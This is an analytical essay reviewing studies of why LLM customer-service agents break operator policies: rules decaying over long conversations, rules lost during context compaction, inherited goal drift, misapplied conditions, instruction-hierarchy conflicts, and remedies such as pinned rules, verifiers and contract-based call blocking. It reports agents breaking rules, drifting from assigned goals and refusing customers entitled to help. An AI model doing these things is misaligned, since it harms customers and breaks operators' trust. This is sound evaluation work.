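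Studies disagree about how well models recover from errors. *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (2026) reports that agents choosing one step at a time rarely recovered from an early wrong turn, while agents that compared the likely results of several future steps consistently did. In an experiment with three older models described in *The Horizon Gap* (2026), the weakest corrected 26.8% of its own errors and the strongest only 16.7%, perhaps because the strongest model's few remaining errors were harder to find. According to *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), the research group METR found that agents can now complete longer tasks mainly because they are more reliable and recover better from errors. METR's finding is compatible with the low correction rates in the experiment if newer agents make fewer mistakes and also get more feedback from their tools, but an experiment on older models can't show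 how current agents behave.

### What multiplication leaves unexplained

An agent with a high single-turn score can still complete few tasks without a violation, even if it remembers every rule and no customer asks for an exception, because the chances of complying at each opportunity multiply. If p is the chance of complying at one opportunity and n is the number of opportunities, the chance of no violation is pⁿ. This formula can fit almost any result after the fact, so a match is informative only if p and n were measured separately. In BABA-Bench, for example, 64% of the cases that Claude Opus 5 completed had no violation, which fits both 14 opportunities at p = 0.969 and 44 opportunities at p = 0.99.

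The formula also cannot reverse the order of two agents that face the same opportunities, unless their rates differ from rule to rule. An average hides such differences. Suppose an agent follows 13 rules 99% of the time and a refund rule only 43% of the time, with one opportunity per rule in each task. Its average is 95%, but it completes only 38% of tasks without breaking a rule. Making the agent perfect on the other 13 rules would raise that figure to 43%, while raising its rate on the refund rule to 99% would raise it to 87%. To improve the refund rate, the company would first have to find out whether the agent forgets the rule, applies it to the wrong facts or gives in when the customer insists.

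## Remembering rules over a long task

An agent that follows a refund rule in a short conversation may still break it in a long one. A policy comes long before many of the actions it governs, unlike the constraint in a single-turn prompt, which comes just before the response.

A rule can lose its effect in three ways. It can remain in the model's input but stop influencing what the model does. A later goal can displace it. Or the agent's software can delete it during context compaction, which replaces the older part of the conversation with a summary to stay within the model's input limit.

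*The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) uses separate labels for failures where the agent fails to follow an instruction that is still in the conversation and failures where the software had cut off or summarised the earlier messages. In one example of the first kind, a user tells a database agent never to touch the payment tables, and during a later cleanup the agent proposes deleting an index on those tables. Across web, operating system, database and robot tasks, these two labels and a third for false assumptions account for only 27.5% of failures. Bad plans and other errors cause most of the rest. None of these tasks is built around a company's policy, though, so lost rules could matter more in customer service.

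### When the rule is still in the input

A model can recall a fact from its input and still fail to act on it. *Hy-MultiTurn* (Ye, Tao et al., 2026) tests this with long Chinese conversations. In one, the user mentions cat hair on the couch and, more than 40 turns later (a turn is one user message and the model's response), asks for flowers for the home. Grok 4.5 recalled both the cat and the fact that lilies are poisonous to cats, but it still recommended other flowers that are poisonous to them.

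*Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (Gamage, 2026) measures how compliance changes as a conversation gets longer. Each of 12 models plays an agent that helps engineers investigate a website failure. In the second turn, the agent reads a file with eight rules. Three require something, such as including the incident number in every response, and five prohibit bullet points, headings, code blocks, the first person and the word "however". The user makes a few specific requests and then repeatedly asks the agent to continue, and nobody asks it to ignore the rules. At a turn between 5 and 25, the user requests a detailed report, and a program checks it against all eight rules.

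These are the results for Mistral Large 3, based on 30 conversations for each length:

| Turn of the report | No bullet points | No code blocks | Include the incident number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 73% | 100% | 100% |
| 10 | 53% | 93% | 100% |
| 16 | 33% | 77% | 100% |
| 25 | 20% | 53% | 100% |

The evidence is thin for Gamage's general conclusion that compliance with prohibitions falls as conversations get longer while compliance with requirements persists. Only four of the 12 models have results for each rule, and one of them, Gemma 4 31B, followed all eight rules at every length. Mistral's compliance with its other three prohibitions was still 87% to 100% at turn 25. Qwen 3.5 often failed from the start to end its responses with a required audit marker. Nemotron became better at meeting requirements as the conversation went on. In *Harness-IF*, Huang and colleagues found similar failure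 rates for required and forbidden actions.

The bullet-point rule may have decayed because it works against a strong habit. Models often use bullet points in reports, whereas they can easily write a report without "however". Models wouldn't include the incident number by default either, but once it has appeared in a few responses, they can copy it from there. Avoiding bullet points leaves no comparable text to copy, and any response that uses them becomes an example of breaking the rule. Gamage acknowledges that the experiment can't separate the effect of this copying from a weakening influence of the policy file.

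All eight rules concern formatting. Gamage uses them as stand-ins for rules such as never revealing a password, because a program can reliably check formatting. Whether adherence to the more serious rules decays at the same rate is untested. Models already tend to refuse to reveal passwords, so I expect those rules to hold up better than a ban on bullet points.

Gamage measures how often each of the 12 models broke at least one rule in its final report. Between turn 5 and turn 25, this rate rose in seven models, fell in three and stayed the same in two. The average rose from 38% to 52%. The ranking of the models changed less, with a rank correlation of 0.79 between the two turns. A check at turn 5 was therefore a decent guide to which models would do better later, but it understated how often most of them would break a rule. Llama 3.3 70B, for example, went from 3% to 47%.

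### Ten turns or fifty

Results from other tests differ on whether length matters. Xu and colleagues found no detectable effect of length between 4 and 10 turns in ComplexIF, and models broke early constraints no more often than recent ones.

Canaverde, Alves and colleagues (2026), in *SEQUOR*, found a clear decline in how well models follow constraints over 50 turns. They collected 1,446 constraints, such as avoiding pronouns, from real chatbot conversations and kept only those that models usually violate when nobody asks for them. A simulated user then asks the model 50 everyday questions in a row. Another language model checks every response against the constraints in force, and it was right about 94% of the time on responses written to satisfy or violate a constraint.

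Average accuracy across 11 models fell by 26% between the first and last turns with one constraint, stated in the first turn. It fell by 38% with three constraints from the start, and by 63% when the user added the second and third constraints later. Part of the 63% drop occurs because the model has to satisfy three constraints at the end but only one at the beginning. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, the best model overall, lost at most 12% with one constraint and 25% with three.

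Some models couldn't fit the whole conversation in their context window, so the software dropped the oldest messages, which could include the constraint. This can't explain the entire decline. In another version of the test, constraints changed at random intervals and the model had always received the current ones within the previous 15 turns. Accuracy still fell by an average of 27%, although the number of constraints in force also varied.

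The effect can appear within ten turns, so too few turns can't be the whole reason the two tests disagree. Mistral's compliance with the bullet-point rule fell by 20 points between turns 5 and 10. In SEQUOR, accuracy jumped when a new constraint replaced one that was five or ten turns old, so accuracy must have already slipped by then.

Who wrote the earlier responses may matter more. In ComplexIF, a strong model wrote them, while in SEQUOR and Gamage's experiment, each model continued from its own responses, including any that broke the rules. Ye and colleagues found that keeping a model's earlier replies in the input helped it respect facts like the cat, but removing them reduced errors with prices and other values that the user had revised.

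ComplexIF's filter for solvable tasks could also have removed some of the cases where length causes trouble. Its constraints were hard from the start, so performance had less room to decline.

Tool output is another difference. Gamage's agent read logs and configuration files, which put more text between the policy and the report. However, tool output isn't necessary for a decline, since SEQUOR found one without any tools. No study here varies length, authorship, tool output and the kind of rule separately, so we can't say how much each contributes.

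In *One Battle After Another*, Jia, Shen and colleagues (2025) tested models in conversations whose topics and constraints changed, and ended each conversation after three failed turns in a row. GPT-5 averaged 14 fully successful turns, compared with about four for the weakest model. Conversations ended most often around turns 4–5 and 11–12, which Jia and colleagues interpret as a limit shared by the models. The peak at turns 4–5 partly reflects the stopping rule, since no conversation could end before its third turn.

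### When a later goal takes over

An agent can still have its instructions in context and yet continue with whatever it has been doing. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a simulated investment fund. The agent was told to reduce emissions until it passed a certain threshold and then maximise profit. It had to notice by itself that it had passed the threshold, after 16 or 32 steps of buying environmentally friendly stocks.

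The newer models consistently recognised that the goal had changed, and most then pursued the new goal, though Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed to do so fully. *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025), an earlier study with the same simulation, found that agents drifted further from their main goal the longer they had pursued an intermediate one. The drift came more from failing to sell the wrong stocks than from buying them.

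Menon and colleagues tested how much earlier actions matter by changing only which model had taken them. When Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash ran the fund from the beginning with the goal of maximising profit, they kept to that goal for 30 steps, despite messages that favoured cutting emissions. When they had the same instructions but took over from GPT-4o-mini, which had drifted towards cutting emissions, they usually continued in that direction. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini returned to the original goal after the same handover.

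This resembles the copying of bullet points, but some of the apparent drift was a misunderstanding. GPT-5-mini recovered fully only when the instructions stated explicitly that the budget included stocks the fund already owned. The experiments also involve a single overall goal that bears on every decision. An airline's policy has many rules that matter only occasionally, so an agent finding a customer a new flight may encounter fewer reminders of them.

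### When a summary deletes the rule

If a rule is no longer in the input, the agent follows it only if its default behaviour happens to comply. *Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) tested how often context compaction has this effect. Each simulated session starts with a rule, such as not emailing anyone outside the company. The agent then handles a series of ordinary requests, and a language model summarises the history. Finally, the user asks for something the rule forbids, such as sending a contract to an outside lawyer. The request includes everything the agent needs, so the agent can't fail just because it lacks information. A program checks whether the agent's tool call breaks the rule.

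Chen ran seven models on nine tasks, three times each, or 189 runs per condition. With the full history in the input, no agent broke a rule. After compaction, agents broke the rule in 30% of runs. Agents that had never received the rule broke it in 47% of runs, so compaction removed nearly two thirds of the rule's effect.

The effect varied greatly between models. DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5 each broke the rule in 59% of runs after compaction, GPT-5.4-mini in 41%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 19% and GLM-5.1 in none. DeepSeek and Kimi did worse than when they had no rule at all. Chen suggests that their summaries made the forbidden task look like ordinary unfinished work.

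The type of rule made an even larger difference:

| Rule | Increase in violations after compaction |
|---|---|
| Write emails only in English | 67 points |
| Do not email people outside the company | 62 points |
| Do not spend more than $100 | 43 points |
| Do not send status reports by email | 43 points |
| Change databases only in the approved region | 33 points |
| Do not delete production data | 14 points |
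| Do not read secret access keys | 10 points |
| Do not disclose a customer's social security number | 0 points |
| Do not turn off audit logging | 0 points |

The top five rules are specific to an organisation, and violations of them rose by an average of 50 points. The other four are general safety norms, and violations of those rose by an average of 6 points. Models already learn in training to refuse many harmful requests, so an agent often keeps to a safety norm even after the summary drops it. It doesn't learn in training that a particular company caps purchases at $100. Most of a company's policy consists of rules that the agent can know only from its input, so a test that covers only safety norms would miss most of the increase in violations.

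Chen also checked whether deletion of the rule caused the violations or whether the agent did worse after any long session. GLM-5.1 never broke the rule when it was visible in a long, unsummarised history, but broke it in 60% of runs when given a summary that left it out. When Chen put the rule back into the same summary, violations fell to zero. Judges also examined 81 summaries from the compaction runs. The agent never broke the rule in the 18 cases where the summary kept it, but broke it in 40% of the other 63.

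The model that writes the summary therefore matters as much as the one that acts on it. When Chen combined three models in both roles on the organisation-specific tasks, GLM-5.1 as the agent broke the rule in 7% of runs with its own summaries and 53% with DeepSeek's. The agent also matters, because with DeepSeek's summaries the violation rate ranged from 33% for Claude to 93% for DeepSeek itself, so Chen goes too far in concluding that the summariser drives the failure and the agent doesn't. A company clearly can't use an agent's instruction-following score to predict whether a different model's summary will preserve its rules.

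The 30% figure also depends on how short the summary has to be. As Chen reduced the limit from 300 words to 15, the share of summaries that preserved the rule fell from 88% to 23%, and violations rose from 7% to 28%. Longer summaries don't guarantee adherence, because long tasks may go through several rounds of compaction. In another experiment, violations reached 78% after four rounds. Chen also found high violation rates with existing agent-building software. With the summariser from LangMem, a memory library, DeepSeek broke the rule in 95% of 20 runs and GLM-5.1 in 70%.

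Companies can avoid this problem for some rules by putting them in the system message, which agent software often leaves intact. Compaction had no effect when the rule was there, but violations rose by 50 points when the rule came from a user message, 45 points when it came from stored memory and 33 points when it came from a tool's output. τ-bench puts its policy in the system message, so its agents would be protected in software that preserves that message. An agent that looks up rules in a collection of documents, as in τ³-Banking, could lose them.

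### What the remedies recover

If a rule has lost its influence because it is far back in the conversation, repeating it should help. Gamage recommends repeating prohibitions at least every 7 turns for Qwen 3.5 and every 10 for Mistral Large 3, but reports no test of this. SEQUOR offers indirect evidence. Whenever the user replaced the old constraint with a new one, average accuracy returned to about its first-turn level, even at turn 41. So the models could still follow a recent instruction late in a long conversation. The recovery didn't last, and accuracy often fell faster after a replacement than at the start. By then, the history contained many responses that didn't follow the new constraint, which may have led the models back towards their old behaviour.

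SEQUOR's result doesn't show how much a company would gain by repeating the same rule, because the model may attend more to a new constraint than to one it has already broken several times.

Restoring deleted rules almost completely solves the problem of deletion. Chen had the software keep a separate copy of each rule and put it back, word for word, after every compaction. Violations fell from 30% to 0% in all seven models. In a test with three models, the agents still completed 99% of the actions that the rules allowed, compared with 90% when the rule was in the ordinary, unsummarised history, so they weren't avoiding violations by refusing everything.

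The copied rule took up only about 47 tokens, the word fragments that models read. An airline's policy is much longer, but pinning the relevant rule alongside 15 others also kept violations at zero. The method works only if the software can identify and quote the rule. It also restores the rule just before the critical request, and the rule could still lose its influence over the next 50 turns, as the ban on bullet points did.

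*Remember When It Matters* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) addresses rules that are present but no longer influence an agent. The paper calls it behavioural state decay when information that should still guide an agent's next action stops doing so. Its solution is a second model, the memory agent, which records requirements, facts and failed attempts from the conversation. Before each step of the main agent, the memory agent either adds a short reminder to the input or adds nothing.

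In one airline task, a customer claimed to have Gold status, but the record showed a regular membership. Without the memory agent, the main agent gave compensation based on the customer's claim. When the memory agent was used, it reminded the main agent to rely on the verified record. In another task, a reminder that basic economy flights can't be changed stopped the main agent from changing one.

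Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 61.8% of 278 τ²-Bench tasks with Claude Opus 4.6 as the memory agent, up from 55.0%. When Opus 4.6 was also the main agent, its success rate rose from 66.2% to 68.7%. Sonnet completed 19 more tasks and Opus 7 more, but each attempted every task only once, so chance could account for some of the gain, especially for Opus.

To find out which part of the system helped, Wu and colleagues tried several variants with Sonnet:

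| Help for the main agent | Airline tasks completed | All tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68% | 55.0% |
| Notes, with reminders only when useful | 78% | 61.2% |
| Notes, with a reminder at every step | 72% | 61.5% |
| All the notes at every step | 74% | 58.6% |
| Reminders from a model that keeps no notes | 62% | 60.8% |

(The full system scores 61.2% here and 61.8% in the main results because the paper gives two different figures for the shop tasks.)

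Overall, a model that kept no notes produced almost the same improvement as the full system, which suggests that forgetting was not the main problem. Much of the gain may come from having a stronger model check Sonnet's work. The notes seem to have mattered more in the airline tasks, where success rose to 78% with them and fell to 62% without them. The airline has the more arbitrary rules, as the experiment without a policy document showed, but the difference is only eight of 50 tasks.

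Even if we take the results at face value, the memory agent fixed only about 15% of Sonnet's failures. The others may have had causes that a reminder can't address, or the reminders may have left out the relevant rule. The results are also completion rates, which don't measure how much the reminders improved policy adherence.

Reasoning before the response also helps models use information from early in a conversation. Ye and colleagues ran five models with reasoning on and off. On the tasks that depend on an early remark, like the one about cat hair, reasoning raised scores by 13 to 21 points. Even with reasoning, the best score was 71.2%, from GPT-5.5, though the researchers had deliberately selected difficult tasks.

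A company can use the same remedies to diagnose a violation in its own logs. If the rule was missing from the agent's input when it acted, the company should check its compaction software. If the rule was there, the company can replay the conversation several times with the rule restated just before the action. If the agent then complies, it had probably lost track of the rule. An agent that still breaks the rule may be applying it to the wrong facts or giving in to the customer.

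## Applying rules to records that change

An agent can be given the right rule and still break it because it has the facts wrong. A word limit applies to every response, and the response itself shows whether the model kept to it. But a rule such as "exchange an order only if it is delivered" depends on a record that the agent has to look up before it acts, and the action may then change that record.

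### The exchange rule, step by step

The τ-bench customer who wanted to exchange a keyboard and a thermostat got only the keyboard. The shop's policy sets several requirements for an exchange, and Yao and colleagues print the code of the exchange tool, so we can see which ones the tool checks:

| Requirement | Where the agent can find out | Does the tool check it? |
|---|---|---|
| The agent has confirmed who the customer is | A search by email, or by name and postcode | No |
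| The order is delivered | The order record | Yes |
| The new item is an available version of the same product | The product record | Yes |
| A gift card, if used, covers any extra cost | The customer's profile | Yes |
| The customer has said "yes" to the details | The conversation | No |
| The list includes every item the customer wants to exchange | Only by asking the customer | No |

The delivery check also enforces the limit of one exchange per order, because a successful exchange changes the order's status.

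GPT-4o confirmed the customer's identity, looked up the order and found that its status was "delivered". The shop had no keyboard that matched all the customer's wishes, so the customer chose one without a backlight. GPT-4o listed the details, including a refund of $3.17, and waited for a "yes". When it called the tool, it had met every requirement in the table except the last.

The customer first asked about "a couple of exchanges" and introduced the keyboard with "Starting with", so the agent had good reason to expect a second item. The policy also required the agent to remind the customer to confirm that the list was complete, and asking would have prevented the failure.

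An agent could recite this rule and still make the same mistake. A single-turn prompt asking how to exchange two items from one delivered order would already contain the important facts. In the conversation, while discussing keyboards, the agent had to ask about the other item first, without a prompt that put the two together. Yao and colleagues did not test GPT-4o's recall of the policy, so we don't know whether it had lost track of the rule or failed to connect it with what the customer said.

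The agent's second mistake was about the record, not the rule. Its note to a human colleague gave the order's old status, although the new status was already in its input, in the result of its first exchange call.

The sequence of two permitted actions can matter too. The agent may change the payment method on a pending order, and the order stays pending. The agent may also change the items, but after that it can't modify or cancel the order. A customer who wants both changes can get them only if the agent changes the payment method first.

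### GPT-4o's failures in 2024

Yao and colleagues examined one attempt at each of the 115 shop tasks. GPT-4o failed 40, of which four were due to errors in the customer's instructions. They sorted the other 36 by cause:

- About 55% involved a wrong detail in a tool call, or wrong or missing information for the customer. One customer wanted a less bright desk lamp, preferably with a mains adapter. The shop had exactly one that fitted, but the agent didn't find it.
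- 25% were wrong decisions, where the agent misunderstood or ignored the shop's rules, as with the keyboard.
- 19% were requests that the agent completed only in part.

Most of these failures were not misapplied rules, but that doesn't mean rules are easy to apply. The shop's policy is close to common sense, since GPT-4o did almost as well without it, and the breakdown leaves out any rules the agent broke in tasks it passed. The figures also describe a 2024 model. A misread record can still lead an agent to break a rule, as with the lamp.

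### Conditions inside a long prompt

A test in which the model has nothing to look up can show whether conditions are difficult in themselves. *AGENTIF* (Qi, Peng and colleagues, 2025) combines the instructions of 50 real agents, including the coding tool Cursor, with user requests to make 707 prompts. The average prompt has 1,723 words and 11.9 constraints. The model writes a single response, and a program, a language model or both check each constraint.

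Some constraints are plain, such as including the keyword "paper". Others are conditional, such as including it only if the response exceeds 100 words. A third group covers tools, such as which functions the model may call and what type of value each accepts. On average, the 15 models satisfied 55% of the plain constraints, 43% of the tool constraints and 36% of the conditional ones. GPT-4o satisfied 58.5% of all constraints, compared with 87.0% on IFEval. No model satisfied every constraint in more than 27.2% of prompts.

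The conditions in AGENTIF depend on the prompt or on the model's own response, so missed look-ups can't explain the low score. Models may reason poorly about conditions, or the conditional constraints may ask for harder things. Qi and colleagues did not test the same constraint with and without its condition, so their results can't separate the two. The score also leaves out constraints whose conditions were not met, so a model loses nothing by applying a rule when it shouldn't. An agent that did this might refuse a customer a refund they were entitled to.

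In AGENTIF's published scores, models that are better at simple formatting constraints show no sign of being better at conditional ones. The formatting constraints, such as bullet points, are the most similar to IFEval's. The rank correlation between formatting and conditional scores is only 0.26 across all 15 models, and −0.43 across the 12 with the best overall scores. GPT-4o, for example, came second on formatting and eleventh on conditions. Neither correlation is distinguishable from zero with so few models, and the top 12 differ by only 6.5 points on conditions. Formatting and tool scores are just as weakly related (0.20), partly because all 15 models scored between 40% and 46% on tools.

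Surge AI, a training data supplier, has tested how well newer models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, follow company handbooks. It changes the rules and thresholds for every task, so a model can't rely on a policy it has seen before. No model met all of a task's criteria more than 25% of the time. A model can miss a criterion without breaking a rule, so this figure understates how often the models followed the handbook.

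### Conditions the agent has to look up

A standard operating procedure is a fixed set of steps that an organisation requires for a task. *SOPBench* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tests whether agents follow such procedures in seven simulated customer services, including a bank and a library. The agent has to check certain conditions before it acts, and each check is a tool call. The test has 167 tools and over 900 cases.

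The first version, *AgentOrca* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2025), had five services and 663 cases. In one group of cases, a customer wants to book a driving test. The customer must be old enough, be eligible for the test and ask for a valid time slot. Li and colleagues create several variants of each case by changing which of these conditions are true. If all three are true, the agent should make the booking. If any is false, it should refuse. An agent that always books or always refuses will fail some of the variants.

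To pass, an agent must take only actions whose conditions are met, leave the database in the correct state and make every required check before acting. An agent that correctly guesses the customer's age instead of looking it up still fails. BABA-Bench also penalises acting on unconfirmed facts, but τ-bench's database comparison can't detect a lucky guess.

In the seven-service version, many strong models passed only 30% to 50% of cases, though reasoning models such as o4-mini did better. In the earlier five-service version, GPT-4o passed 69%, and the six other models that Li and colleagues ran on every service passed between 31% and 49%. The ranking depended on the service. Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed more bank cases than GPT-4o (72% to 65%) but about half as many library cases (33% to 65%).

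Li and colleagues also recorded the types of error in the earlier version. The agents most often skipped required checks or made them in the wrong order, and next most often misjudged whether an action was allowed. They rarely used a tool incorrectly. Pass rates fell as the number of conditions grew for every model except GPT-4o. Those same models did noticeably better when the researchers showed them only the tools and rules that a case needed, so part of the difficulty was finding the relevant rules in a long list.

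How well a model follows a procedure also depends on how the procedure is written. In *Compile, Then Page*, Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026) rewrote SOPBench's procedures as pseudo-code, which is text structured like a computer program, and ran six models on them. Scores rose by up to 16 points where models had done badly with the original prose, and never fell significantly. The facts and conditions were the same, so those models had failed partly because they couldn't work out the procedure from the prose.

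### Blocking forbidden calls

If an agent is bad at deciding whether a rule allows an action, software can decide for it. Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026), in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, do this with temporal contracts, which are formal rules about the sequence of an agent's actions. One of their examples requires approval before any refund and limits refunds to $42. It can be written as

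(¬refund U approval) ∧ G(refund → amount ≤ 42)

where ¬ means "not", U means "until", ∧ means "and", and G means "always". The software reads each proposed tool call before it runs. If the call would make the contract impossible to satisfy, the software blocks it and tells the agent why, for instance that it must check the policy first. No language model takes part in the check.

Xiao and colleagues ran Gemini 2.5 Flash on 40 tasks from each of SOPBench's seven services. They measured how often it completed tasks that the procedure permitted and how often the forbidden action was correctly avoided or blocked:

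| Setup | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks handled correctly | Extra time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent without the procedure | 91% | 32% | none |
| Procedure in the agent's prompt | 64% | 94% | 0.9 seconds |
| Second language model judges each call | 24% | 98% | 1.3 seconds |
| Contracts | 90% | 98% | 0.1 seconds |

Once the agent had the procedure, it avoided most forbidden actions, but its completion rate for permitted tasks was 27 percentage points lower. Its main fault was therefore refusing customers it should have helped. The completion rate for permitted tasks fell as the number of conditions rose, from 87% for tasks with the fewest conditions to 18% for those with ten or more.

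Compounding errors may explain much of this drop. To complete a permitted task, the agent has to recognise that every condition is met, but it can correctly refuse a forbidden task for the wrong reason. If an agent wrongly judged each condition unmet 13% of the time, independently of the others, it would complete 87% of permitted tasks with one condition and 19% of those with twelve. The match with the results is only suggestive, because the groups contain different kinds of tasks.

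The agent with contracts completed nearly all the permitted tasks without the procedure in its prompt. This suggests that Gemini could carry out the steps but had trouble deciding from the text whether the procedure allowed them. Other models fail differently. With the procedure in its prompt, the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite often did what it should have refused, handling only 45% of forbidden tasks correctly.

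The result for contracts is close to a best case. Xiao and colleagues built the contracts from conditions that SOPBench publishes in structured form, and SOPBench grades agents with code that checks the same conditions. A company would first have to translate its written policy into such conditions. Two of the three researchers also work at Sponsio Labs, whose software was the starting point for the system.

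τ²-Bench's policies are ordinary prose, and there the contracts covered only 37 rules that software could decide from the tool calls and their order. They left out rules that depend on facts in the company's database, which include many of the conditional rules. One of the 37 forbids the agent to write to the customer and call a tool in the same turn. Claude 3.7 broke it in 97% to 99% of the runs it passed. This rule requires no look-up and no reasoning about the customer's case, so even a rule of the simplest kind can go almost entirely ignored.

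A contract that allowed only one exchange call would not have helped the customer with the thermostat, because the first call had already caused the problem. A better contract would require the agent to ask, before making that call, whether the list was complete. A contract can check for this because it can also search the agent's messages for particular words.

### Guiding the whole procedure

In τ²-Bench's telecom tasks, the agent often has to find the cause of a fault, tell the customer what to do on their phone and then verify that it worked. The agent may get these steps wrong without changing any records itself, so software that checks only the agent's changes to records would have nothing to block.

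*PolicyGuide* addresses this by following the whole conversation. A language model first converts the policy into a graph of steps and decisions. Before the agent answers each customer message, a verifier finds the first step that the agent has not completed and tells the agent what to do next. The verifier accepts a fact about the customer's case only if a tool has confirmed it, but takes the customer's choices and consent from their messages. After each customer message, the software blocks the agent's first premature attempt to change a record.

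With GPT-5.4 as both agent and verifier, the share of tasks completed in all four attempts rose from 46% to 62% for the airline and from 19% to 61% for telecom. For the shop, it rose by less than 2 points, which could be chance. PolicyGuard, a system that checks only proposed changes to records, reached 58% for the airline but 20% for telecom.

On the airline tasks, GPT-5.4 alone consistently refused forbidden changes in 75% of the relevant tasks but completed permitted changes in only 19%. Adding PolicyGuard raised the refusal rate to 100% but left the completion rate at 19%. PolicyGuide raised the two rates to 92% and 35%, so it was less reliable than PolicyGuard at refusing forbidden changes but completed more of the permitted ones.

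Other versions of the system help to locate the cause. These are the shares of tasks completed in all four attempts, with a smaller set of 40 tasks each for the shop and telecom:

| Help for the agent | Airline | Shop | Telecom |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.0% | 57.5% | 25.0% |
| Graph in the agent's own prompt | 48.0% | 35.0% | 32.5% |
| Verifier with the ordinary policy text | 52.0% | 57.5% | 35.0% |
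| Verifier with the graph | 62.0% | 72.5% | 67.5% |

The shop column overstates the benefit, since the gain almost disappeared on the full set of 114 tasks. The telecom result is more consistent. Putting the graph in the agent's prompt didn't improve its success with permitted changes in any of the three businesses, so knowing the procedure wasn't enough without something to keep track of the agent's position in it.

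The verifier and the agent were also the same model, GPT-5.4. It could evidently recognise many of the missing steps when checking for them was its only task, but it didn't reliably do so while serving the customer. This suggests that the agent failed more because it skipped or misplaced steps than because it couldn't understand the conditions.

Doing steps in the wrong order is the most likely explanation in telecom, where 54% of the policy's requirements belong to an ordered sequence. Two researchers wrote a checklist of the correct sequence for these tasks, such as diagnosing the fault before trying to fix it. PolicyGuide raised the share of runs that succeeded and met every applicable check from 17.5% to 56.2%. Only 4.7% of the airline policy's requirements are ordered, so the 16-point gain there must have come mostly from something other than better ordering. The verifier requires confirmed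 facts, which may have prevented missed look-ups, but the experiments don't test this separately.

The verifier costs about $0.40 extra per conversation and can introduce new errors. In one audit, ten of 18 failures occurred because the verifier transferred the customer to a human too early. A stronger agent may not need the full system. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 72% of the airline tasks in all four attempts without help and 78% with either PolicyGuide or PolicyGuard.

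### Keeping the facts in view

An agent may also look up the right fact and then lose track of it in long tool results. Tao, Tao and Wang (2026), in *Intent-Driven Situation Tracking for User-Centric Multi-Turn Agents*, try to prevent this by keeping current facts in a separate list. Software copies the facts from the tool results and replaces old values with new ones. The agent adds what the customer wants, what information is missing and which rules apply.

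When a new fact conflicts with one of those rules, the software marks the request as blocked. In one airline task, the record shows a basic economy ticket, so the software blocks the flight change and the agent turns to cancelling and rebooking. In the keyboard conversation, such a list would have shown the status "exchange requested" after the first call. The agent could have used it to correct its note to its colleague, but the exchange would already have gone through without the thermostat.

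All eight models in the study completed more τ-bench tasks with the list. GPT-5.5's score rose from 77.5% to 80.5% on the retail tasks and from 63.5% to 66.5% on the airline tasks. The method needs no extra model calls, and it took the fewest turns across the study's three tests. Summarising the history instead reduced GPT-5.5's scores to 52.0% and 48.5%. Tao and colleagues suggest that the summaries dropped order numbers, statuses and other exact values, so context compaction can remove the facts a rule depends on as well as the rule itself.

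Tao and colleagues sorted runs from τ-bench and another test by their main error to see which errors the list prevented. The share of runs in which the agent left out a fact fell from 14% to 8%, and the share with missing information fell from 8% to 5%. The share with a broken rule or other constraint stayed between 5% and 8% with every method. Lost facts therefore account for some failed tasks but apparently for few of the broken rules.

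Tao and colleagues attribute the remaining violations partly to an imperfect understanding of the rules. Another possible explanation is that the agent itself lists which rules apply, so the software never checks the facts against a rule the agent overlooks. A company could test this by entering the relevant rules itself. If violations then fell, that would show the agent had been overlooking rules it could apply.

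## Rules that conflict with the user's request

An agent that knows the rule and has the facts right can still break the rule because the customer asks it to. IFEval doesn't test for this because its constraints come from the user, so a model that obeys them is also doing what the user wants.

### Whose instruction comes first

Companies that train models teach them to rank instructions by their source. OpenAI ranks them in the order system, developer, user, tool. System messages come from OpenAI, developer messages from the company that builds a product on the model, and tool messages from databases, web pages and similar sources. The airline in τ-bench is a developer in this sense, but "operator" is a clearer term because another company developed the model. OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), a public document on how the company's models should behave, tells models to honour a user's request unless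 it conflicts with instructions from the operator or OpenAI.

Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, write this order as a procedure. It starts with B₀, the set of all possible responses, and takes the sources from highest to lowest priority. If Cᵢ is the set of responses that source i would accept, then

Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if at least one response is in both sets, and Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ otherwise.

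The model should apply instructions in order of priority, with the operator's before the user's, and set aside any that would leave no possible response. If the operator requires English and the user wants fewer than 100 words, the model should answer in English in fewer than 100 words. If the user wants Spanish, the model can't satisfy both and should still answer in English.

Taken literally, the formula treats everything a source asks for as one set. If a user asks for Spanish and fewer than 100 words, and only the request for Spanish conflicts with a rule, the formula drops the word limit too. In the text, Guo and colleagues drop only the conflicting instruction. This makes more sense for customer service, because a customer who asks for a forbidden flight change and a permitted extra bag should still get the bag.

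When two instructions from the same source conflict, explicit ones beat implicit ones and later ones beat earlier ones, according to the summary in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*. A user who asks for Spanish and then for French should get French. A model that always follows the latest instruction gets this right, and it also does well on IFEval, where the latest message is the only one. But an agent reads the policy first and the customer's message last, so the same habit leads it to break the policy whenever the two conflict.

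The official order is partly a goal. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) acknowledges that its production models do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec.

### IFEval with a conflict added

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *IHEval*, measured what a conflict does to performance on IFEval's own constraints. They ran each prompt in three versions:

- Reference: the formatting rule and the request are in one user message, as in IFEval.
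- Aligned: the rule moves to the system message, which here stands for the operator, and the request stays in the user message.
- Conflict: the user message also contains a formatting rule that is incompatible with the first one.

In every version, a program checks whether the response follows the original rule. These are the scores for six of the 13 models:

| Model | Reference | Aligned | Conflict |
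|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 89.0% | 85.6% | 49.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 88.3% | 82.9% | 14.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | 84.5% | 82.3% | 33.9% |
| Mistral Large | 83.6% | 81.7% | 25.2% |
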